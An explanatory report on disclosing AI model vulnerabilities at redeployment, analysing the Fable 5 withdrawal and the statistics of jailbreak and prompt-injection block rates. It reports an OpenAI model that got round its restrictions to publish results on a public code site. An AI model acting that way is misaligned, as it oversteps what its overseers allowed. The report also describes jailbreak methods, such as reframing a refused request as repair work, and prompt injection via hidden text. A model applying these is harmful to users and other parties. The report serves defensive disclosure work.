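# Disclosing AI model vulnerabilities and the likelihood of exploitation before a model is redeployed

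## What a redeployment disclosure is and what it can contain

A redeployment disclosure is the account a developer gives of a flaw in an AI model when it returns that model to service. Typically, a company offers a model to the public, and someone discovers that the model can do things the company meant to prevent. The company then withdraws the model or restricts who may use it. When the company later redeploys the model, it has to decide what to tell users, other companies and governments about what went wrong. The document that explains the model's return is called the redeployment notice.

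Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launch, when the US government imposed export controls after learning of a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is its redeployment notice. Three weeks later, OpenAI published a comparable account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model that only its own staff had used. OpenAI had paused access because the model took actions nobody had authorised, then restored limited access.

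### The parts of a deployed model

The system that users call "the model" has several parts. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output. Safety training adjusts the weights so that the model declines dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block the ones they classify as dangerous. Monitoring tracks how people use the model or what the model itself does. Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, while OpenAI built a monitor that follows a long-running session as a whole and can pause it. Access controls determine who may use the model. Safety training, classifiers, monitoring and access controls are all safeguards.

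Companies can sell one set of weights as two products. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards. A statement that a model "is back" therefore leaves unclear which product has returned, what safeguards it has, and who can use it.

The developer may have changed only the safeguards. Anthropic's notice describes a new classifier for Fable 5 and mentions no change to the weights. When the classifier blocks a request, an older and less capable model (the fallback model) answers instead. The developer may also have changed the weights, as OpenAI did when it trained its long-running model to retain instructions over long sessions, or changed who can use the model. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, and the US government also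 asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, ranks such responses by strength, from patching one flaw, through broader safeguard corrections and identity checks, to cutting off public access.

A new classifier leaves the model's underlying capability unchanged, so anyone who gets past the classifier can use the same model as before. New weights make a somewhat different model, so test results from the old one no longer apply exactly. An access rule may not repair any vulnerability, in which case protection depends entirely on how well the company knows its customers.

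### Kinds of vulnerability

In software, a vulnerability is a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, explicit or implicit; that is the definition in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. For an AI model the policy is whatever the developer meant to prevent, and violations come about in three ways:

- **Jailbreaks.** A user words a request so that it gets past the safeguards. In the early days of ChatGPT, as CNAS recounts, people could add one well-known passage of text to almost any forbidden question and receive an answer. A jailbreak that works across a whole class of harmful requests is universal, and one that unblocks a single behaviour is narrow.
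- **Prompt injection.** Someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on another person's behalf. The example that David C gives in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, is a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it.
- **The model's own unwanted behaviour.** The model does something its user or developer ruled out, with no attacker involved. OpenAI's long-running model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat channel, and it got round its restrictions and published them on a public code site.

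The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are not used uniformly. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Separating them is useful for disclosure because the person who jailbreaks a model is its user and any victims are other people, whereas the user is often the victim of a prompt injection and needs the notice to protect themselves. When a model misbehaves unprompted, "likelihood of exploitation" isn't quite the right phrase, and the relevant measure is how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

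### How software companies disclose flaws

Over decades, software vendors have settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it once the vendor has had time to fix it. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into six phases. A researcher discovers the flaw, then reports it to the vendor or to a coordinator. An analyst confirms the report and ranks it against others. The vendor develops and tests a fix. The public learns of the flaw and the fix together, and finally whoever runs the software installs the fix.

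The delay exists because a warning published before a fix is available can help attackers until the fix arrives. Under the field's older norms, the embargo lasted a few months, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). It can't last indefinitely, because leaks grow more likely with time and with the number of parties, and a second researcher may find the same flaw. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner. When the embargo ends, the vendor usually releases a patch together with a security advisory. The advisory tells the public about the vulnerability and how to apply the patch (CERT/CC, *Response Process*), and it is the closest analogue to a redeployment notice.

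Two numbers help readers decide how urgently to act on an advisory. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades severity from 0 to 10. In version 3, the one most widely used, scores up to 3.9 are Low, up to 6.9 Medium, up to 8.9 High and the rest Critical, as Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) set out in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. The score adds an exploitability term to an impact term. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, give the formulas. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component they are:

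- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability
- Base score = Exploitability + Impact, rounded and capped at 10 (and 0 where there is no impact)

"Exploitability" in this formula means how easy the attack is for someone who already knows of the flaw, not how likely anyone is to try it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will attempt to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model trained on past attacks recalculates this estimate daily, using data such as published exploit code and activity that sensors detect on real networks.

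A severe flaw may still be unlikely to be exploited. *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), a guide from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, compares two flaws in a test application, both with a severity of 9.8. EPSS put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 1% for one and 0.08% for the other. Hellsten and colleagues convert a 30-day probability p into a yearly one with 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), on the admittedly naive assumption that p stays constant. Their formula gives the two flaws yearly probabilities of roughly 12% and 1%. These figures estimate the chance of an attempt against any system anywhere, not against a particular reader's system.

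According to Hellsten and colleagues' summary, Tan and colleagues examined about 132,000 CVSS-scored flaws and 270,000 EPSS records and found no clear correlation between a flaw's severity and its likelihood of exploitation.

Neither number is especially dependable. A survey of 196 professional users of CVSS, in the same summary, found that ratings differed between assessors and even for the same assessor over time. Koscinski and colleagues followed 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found that, of those later confirmed as exploited, fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50% on EPSS beforehand, so a defender who waited for that score would have been too late for the rest. That threshold is demanding, since the vast majority of flaws score below 1% and even a score of 10% would stand out. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper by EPSS's developers, had reported that their new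 model was 82% better than its predecessors at distinguishing exploited flaws from the rest.

What AI developers can usefully take from software security is mostly the practice of separating a flaw's severity from its likelihood of exploitation. Anthropic and several partners have begun work on a severity scale for jailbreaks similar to CVSS, but a developer that rates a flaw as minor on any severity scale still hasn't disclosed how likely it is to be exploited.

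### Where the comparison with software fails

A software flaw often has an exact repair. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never reads the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. David C explains that a model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far and does not distinguish instructions from data, so there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. CNAS attributes jailbreaks to a related problem, that training only approximates the line between requests to refuse and requests to answer, which leaves gaps. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

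The proof rules out a perfect defence, but it doesn't establish how much work an attacker would need to exploit the remaining gaps. CNAS also cites an Anthropic result from January 2026 in which testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a defence without finding a universal jailbreak. Individual repairs may still be quick. Google has argued that such problems need long-term effort, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A developer can therefore often repair a known flaw but still be unable to promise that a variant won't work. An accurate description of such a repair gives the share of attempts it stops, whereas a software vendor could often just state which version fixed the flaw.

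An AI company that runs a model on its own servers installs fixes itself instead of relying on customers to do it, so a new classifier protects every customer at once. This mostly eliminates the period when a flaw is public but many customers haven't patched it, which removes much of the reason for secrecy after the repair.

That holds only if the flaw affects only one company's model, and jailbreaks often affect several. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Software has multi-vendor flaws too, but there the affected products often share a component, and someone can list them. Two AI models may share no code, so the only way to learn whether a technique transfers is to try it on each. A detailed notice from the first company to finish its repair could then help attackers exploit the other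 companies' models. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) observes that flaws affecting everyone are still reported to only one company.

A developer can fully withdraw a model only if it holds the only copies. Companies that publish their weights for anyone to download cannot recall them. They can release a better version, but the old one stays in circulation, and its users can run it without the developer's classifiers or retrain it until little of the safety training is left. *Policy Pulse* makes this point about the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose "uncontrolled fine-tunes" disclosure now has to cover. When the developer of such a model announces a flaw, it may have no remedy to offer.

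The severity of a vulnerability also depends on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is more serious in a system with autonomous access to a company's production infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS leaves each organisation to adjust for this, and Resilient Cyber, drawing on years of observing that practice, expects most of them not to.

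### Seven questions for a full disclosure

Proposals for standard forms in AI have so far mainly covered reports sent to companies. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which introduced a paper by 34 authors, offered a standardised flaw report for researchers. A later audit of 12 reporting systems, *FLARE-AI* (2026), found that the people who receive reports still lack standardised information they can act on. Readers of a redeployment notice have much the same problem. Software practice and the particular features of AI models suggest seven questions that a full disclosure answers.

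1. **Who found what, and when?** The dates show how long the flaw was open. The finder matters because, as CERT/CC warns, what one person can find somebody else can too. None of this requires printing the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work at a high level after the repair.

2. **What caused it?** A classifier that misses a certain style of request needs a different repair from a model that forgets its instructions. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, and trained against that. A developer that doesn't know the cause can block only the symptom.

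3. **What does it allow?** The answer has to be comparative. If free tools or weaker models already do the same thing, the flaw gives an attacker little, however alarming the output looks. This difference is the capability gain, also called uplift.

4. **How likely is exploitation?** EPSS shows the minimum form of an answer: a probability, a period, and a statement of whose systems the figure refers to. Whether anyone has already exploited the flaw belongs here as well.

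5. **What did the developer change?** Safeguards, weights or access, and from what date. Users also need to know what they will notice, such as more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

6. **What risk remains?** This is the residual risk. David C advises that where a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool, and nobody can follow that advice without some description of the remainder. A success rate against the one reported technique is a start, though it says little about variants. OpenAI went a step further and listed examples of what its new monitor had missed.

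7. **Who outside the company checked?** A developer that grades its own flaw has a reason to grade it leniently. A name alone is thin evidence, however. Readers also need to know what the outside testers had access to, what they tried, and whether they were free to publish a result the company disliked.

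## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. In its launch post, Anthropic said Fable's safeguards were deliberately overcautious but passed requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a short trial.

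Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company notified the US government several times before the release and that officials did not object.

### From release to shutdown

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and has at least $13 billion in the company. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs these events from interviews with people on several sides. It reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier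 models, not only Anthropic's. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

On Friday the government asked Anthropic to take the model down. According to Anthropic's side, officials on a 1 p.m. call cited a national security threat, gave no details and set a 90-minute deadline. An official told Axios that the two sides had already been talking for hours. Anthropic left the model up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

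Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026), though it cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from an adversary's military. According to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, the letter expressed fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Neither report says the letter included a technical description of a flaw.

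### From shutdown to return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer can currently build.

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

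On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. Lutnick acted after Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. DW's summary doesn't mention the new safety classifier that Anthropic had built in the meantime. The Fox Business article *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

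### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public description of the research comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic gave her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems. Fable refused, but it complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

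Anthropic describes the result differently in its redeployment notice. It says the technique got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Moussouris doesn't mention an exploit, but her test scripts and Anthropic's demonstration may overlap. To check that a patch works, a programmer often has to attempt the attack it should stop, so the same code can serve as a test or as the beginning of an attack.

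The two descriptions of the flaws don't quite match either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the flaws previously known and minor. That fits the catalogued flaws better than the planted ones, and Anthropic may have been describing only part of the material. The difference matters because a model could have read about a catalogued flaw during training, but it can find a planted one only by analysing the code.

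### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's argument that the finding was minor relies largely on a test it ran on less capable models, both its own and other companies'. Anthropic reports that "many" of them could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and names three. For the exploit demonstration, it names eight models and says every model it tested succeeded.

| Model | Identified the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
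|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7; GPT-5.4 | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic has good evidence about the exploit, which is the more alarming part of the finding. If a model as modest as Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, an attacker gains almost nothing by extracting it from Fable. The evidence on finding the flaws is weaker. Anthropic doesn't report whether the other five models failed at this or weren't tested on it, how many attempts each model had, or whether anyone told the models where to look, which would make the task much easier.

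The test also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it measures what those researchers obtained with the technique, and somebody else might have obtained more. Anthropic says the model underneath Fable finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other. If the same rewording had worked on harder code, it could have produced results that Haiku or GPT-5.5 could not match. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but it does not describe trying the technique on harder targets. Such a test would have addressed the government's worry much more directly.

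### Disagreement over severity and response

Administration officials described a far more serious flaw. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The article offers no evidence for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with Moussouris's reading of the Amazon paper. The other five companies may have found something worse, but the article doesn't describe their work.

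Officials also gave reasons for the shutdown that had little to do with a particular jailbreak. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, possibly within a few weeks. That would have applied however quickly Anthropic fixed the flaw. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, and Anthropic had already angered officials by widening access to Mythos. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. The Amazon finding set off the directive, but it was probably not the only cause.

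On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, CNAS attributed the directive to Anthropic's failure to fix the jailbreak and disable access immediately. It also reported that officials had heard that Amazon and several other companies had broken the safeguards, but it did not independently confirm this.

The charge that Anthropic was slow is partly true. Nobody disputes that it kept Fable running after officials asked for its removal. If Amazon reported promptly, as Herrera and Nolan write, Anthropic also knew of the technique before the government called. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and that the company never refused to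 fix anything. These statements can all be accurate. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice it had to either withdraw a product it considered safe or refuse.

Amazon has said little publicly. Its spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative, although an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model. Amazon has since joined Anthropic in drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. This suggests that the two companies still have a working relationship, but it doesn't show how serious Amazon thought its finding was.

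Moussouris argues that the researchers did not bypass anything, because Fable was helping them find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, as defenders have to do. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026). Still, Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she had spent years on an official US expert group negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. Her post is based on reading the paper rather than on her own tests, so it is good evidence of what the researchers did but weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do with the same method. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, but Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. The letter therefore shows how much defenders value the model but adds little evidence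 about the severity of this flaw.

### The notice against the seven questions

Anthropic published the redeployment notice on 30 June. It is fairly long and, on some of the seven questions, more informative than a typical software advisory.

Anthropic names Amazon's researchers and gives the date of the directive, but doesn't say when Amazon found or reported the flaw, so readers can't tell how long Anthropic knew about it before the shutdown. It doesn't mention the other five companies. Anthropic writes that the jailbreaks reported so far were all minor, but doesn't disclose how many there were or who reported them.

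According to the notice, the technique reached into Fable's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. The notice doesn't explain why this happened, but a longer document that Anthropic published in July, after the redeployment, suggests a reason. It lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as a harmless activity that the classifiers are not meant to block, and finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk work that they block only in part. But a model has to find an unidentified flaw before it can fix it, so a permitted request can contain a restricted one. If this is what happened, the problem was where Anthropic drew the line between permitted and restricted work, and retraining the classifier moves that line without removing the overlap.

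The July document also complicates Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work. In it, Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The single demonstration in Amazon's report looks like something Fable's safeguards should have stopped, even if weaker models could produce it too.

**What the flaw allows.** The comparison with weaker models makes this the notice's best answer, subject to the gaps already described.

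Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely the technique was to be exploited, or report whether anyone apart from the researchers had used it. It was in a good position to check, because it keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and on 30 June it should still have had the records of every day since launch. A search might have been inconclusive, since any programmer who asks a model to repair code is making much the same request without trying to get round a safeguard, but even an inconclusive result would have been worth publishing. The notice also proposes four criteria for grading jailbreaks, two of which concern how quickly a technique could become a real-world problem, but Anthropic doesn't apply them to this technique.

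The new classifier targets the reported behaviour, and users receive a notification when it diverts their request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's notice warns that it will flag more harmless requests in everyday coding and debugging, but gives no false-positive rate from before or after the change. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions can't be used instead, because it covers biology and other subjects as well as cybersecurity and includes requests that the classifiers were right to block. The notice doesn't update that figure either. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would hamper defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that this has now happened. She has no measurements either, so the extent of the effect on defenders remains a matter of impression.

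Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may give information too sparse to help an attacker. The notice doesn't include the number of trials, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the trials included rewordings of the technique. It expects people to find more jailbreaks and says complete protection is probably impossible.

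Anthropic also writes that nobody has discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 without mentioning AISI's progress towards one, which Anthropic had disclosed at launch. According to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's model card, AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. In assessing the relaunched model's remaining risk, whether the new classifier stops AISI's method matters at least as much as whether it stops Amazon's.

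Anthropic writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The old safeguards had let the Amazon technique through, so this praise for both doesn't indicate how much the repair improved them.

In the notice, Anthropic lists several commitments to the government, including early access for official testers and quick notification of significant jailbreaks. It also doesn't mention that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments. A business that builds on Fable would want to know this, because a second withdrawal could be as sudden as the first.

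Later documents fill only some of the gaps. The July document details which activities the classifiers should block or allow and includes a first draft of the severity scale, but its text adds no trial count or false-positive rate. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic can evidently measure how often its safeguards interrupt users, but this figure is relative and doesn't apply to the cyber classifier. In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for the successor model, Fable 5.1, that the new model's safeguards should block the same potentially risky exchanges as Fable 5's but would allow some vulnerability discovery. Anthropic had thus begun to allow, in a stronger model, work close to what it had tightened its safeguards against in June.

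## Estimating how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited

For a jailbreak to do harm, someone has to learn the technique, try it on the model, get past the safeguards, obtain something useful that they couldn't have got elsewhere, and not be stopped in time. The expected number of harmful uses in a month is the number of people who learn the technique, multiplied by the chance of each later step given the ones before it. In an invented example, 1,000 people learn a technique, 5% of them try it, 60% of those get past the safeguards, 10% of those obtain something useful, and half of those aren't stopped in time, which gives 1.5 harmful uses a month. Because the factors are multiplied, a tenfold error in any one of them causes a tenfold error in the estimate, even if the others are accurate.

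Developers mostly measure whether an attempt gets past the safeguards. In its notice for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and its comparison with weaker models partly measures usefulness. Anthropic also argues, without giving figures, that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", which should limit how many people ever have one, and that further layers of defence should limit the damage when one works. Outside testers, however, have begun to estimate the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak, as in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The notice doesn't discuss how many people would try the technique.

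The steps that developers don't measure may matter as much as the ones they do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each with four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline, and all four factors contributed to the increase. The paper describes these results as tentative, and they concern AI assistance in general rather than any one jailbreak. If they are roughly right, a developer that reports only a block rate covers only part of one of the four factors.

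### From a block rate to a chance of success

A 99% block rate protects much less well against several hundred attempts than against one. Let q be the probability that a single attempt passes. If attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.01, that is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. With q = 0.001, it is 10% and 26%. A block rate reported as "over 99%" could mean a q of just under 0.01 or of 0.001, so the missing decimal place makes a large difference to the estimate.

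Real attempts don't each have an independent chance of success. For example, if a classifier always misses one kind of request in a hundred and always catches the other ninety-nine, its average q is 1%. But someone who keeps repeating a request it catches will never get through, and someone who happens on the kind it misses will succeed every time.

Published tests on prompt injection show how far off the formula can be. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The figures for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card, come from a test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 covers coding tasks, on which Gray Swan's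 automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table compares each observed result with the formula's prediction, based on the success rate of a single attempt.

| Test | Single attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99% | 78.6% |
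| Fable 5.1, coding, with injection safeguards | 2.05% | 200 | 98% of scenarios | 18 of 40 scenarios (45%) |

The formula works well for ten attempts but poorly for a hundred or more. In the Fable 5.1 test, about 164 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all of them in 18 scenarios. In each of the other 22 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. When weaknesses cluster like this, the formula overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed against a particular target.

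A block rate measured on a fixed list of prompts can also understate q for a patient attacker, because it leaves out what attackers learn between attempts. Fable 5 users are notified when a classifier diverts their request, which is fair to honest programmers but also shows attackers which wording to change. Anthropic tries to reproduce this learning with an automated attacker that has 400 calls to the model. It sees which requests the safeguards block and can rewind a conversation to try something else, so its later attempts should be better than its first.

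Account bans reduce n, the number of attempts an attacker can make. Suppose a company closes an account after five blocked requests, and q, the chance that each attempt succeeds, is 1%. Each account then gives an attacker about a 5% chance of success, and making 100 attempts takes 20 accounts. Identity checks make it slower to get each new account. This protection is much weaker against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company. As Anthropic points out, one malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes, and every agent that summarises an inbox is another attempt.

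New variants of an attack raise q. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). In September, it reported 4.8% on an updated version of the benchmark. The update added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the new runs also let a fallback model answer some requests. The added attacks probably account for most of the difference. For a notice about one reported technique, the equivalent danger is a rewording that the new classifier was not trained on.

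An attack that gets past a model's safeguards need not produce anything harmful. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and judged one to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that were each allowed. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, but each relied on a second, weaker model for the critical steps. The number of successes is therefore 11, 10, 4 or 0, depending on the definition, and readers can't tell from an attack success rate alone which definition the company used.

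### What a clean test supports

A test that produces no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is a 95% upper bound because, at any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the rate is under 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is under 0.1%.

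Few publications give such a bound when they report a zero, but *AI Security Leaderboard* does. Human reviewers found no false alarms in 100 harmless answers from one model that an automated grader had scored. The paper reports an error rate of 0.0%, with an interval reaching to 3.7%. The upper limit is a little above 3% because the interval is two-sided and uses a slightly different method.

By contrast, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, citing the model's system card. That figure must be for the model with its safeguards on, because Anthropic gives 3.70% without them in the same card. No successes in 129 scenarios supports an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would work. Running each scenario many times would hardly lower that bound, because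 repeats within a scenario are closely related, as the Fable 5.1 results show.

If one attack gets through during testing, a tester needs about 475 trials rather than 300 to support "under 1%" with 95% confidence. A few attempts apparently still got some information out of the repaired Fable 5, so Anthropic would need at least several hundred trials to support the "over 99%" in its notice with the same confidence.

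The bound applies only to the kind of attack tested. If none of 300 rewordings of the Amazon prompt succeeded, that would support a claim about rewordings of that prompt. It would be almost no evidence about a different technique, because the 300 are not a random sample of everything attackers might think of, and nobody knows how to draw one.

### Anthropic's rates for its browser agent

Anthropic's figures for its browser agent are among the most detailed any developer has published about a vulnerability. The agent is a Chrome extension that lets Claude operate a user's browser, which exposes it to prompt injection on every page it reads. Anthropic opened it to 1,000 users as a pilot in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that in a test of 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In a separate test of four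 browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic evidently also thought it too high for a general release, and said it wanted to bring the figures much closer to zero first. In November 2025, it extended the product to everyone on its most expensive individual plan and reported a rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. It wrote in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* that 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

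The latest figures, from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026), show that no attack in the original test still worked against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore replaced that test with a harder one built from attacks from professional testers.

| Test | Model | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
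| August 2025 | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | – | about 1% |
| August 2026, new test | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards of November 2025) |
| August 2026, new test | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026, new test | Fable 5 | – | 0.3% |

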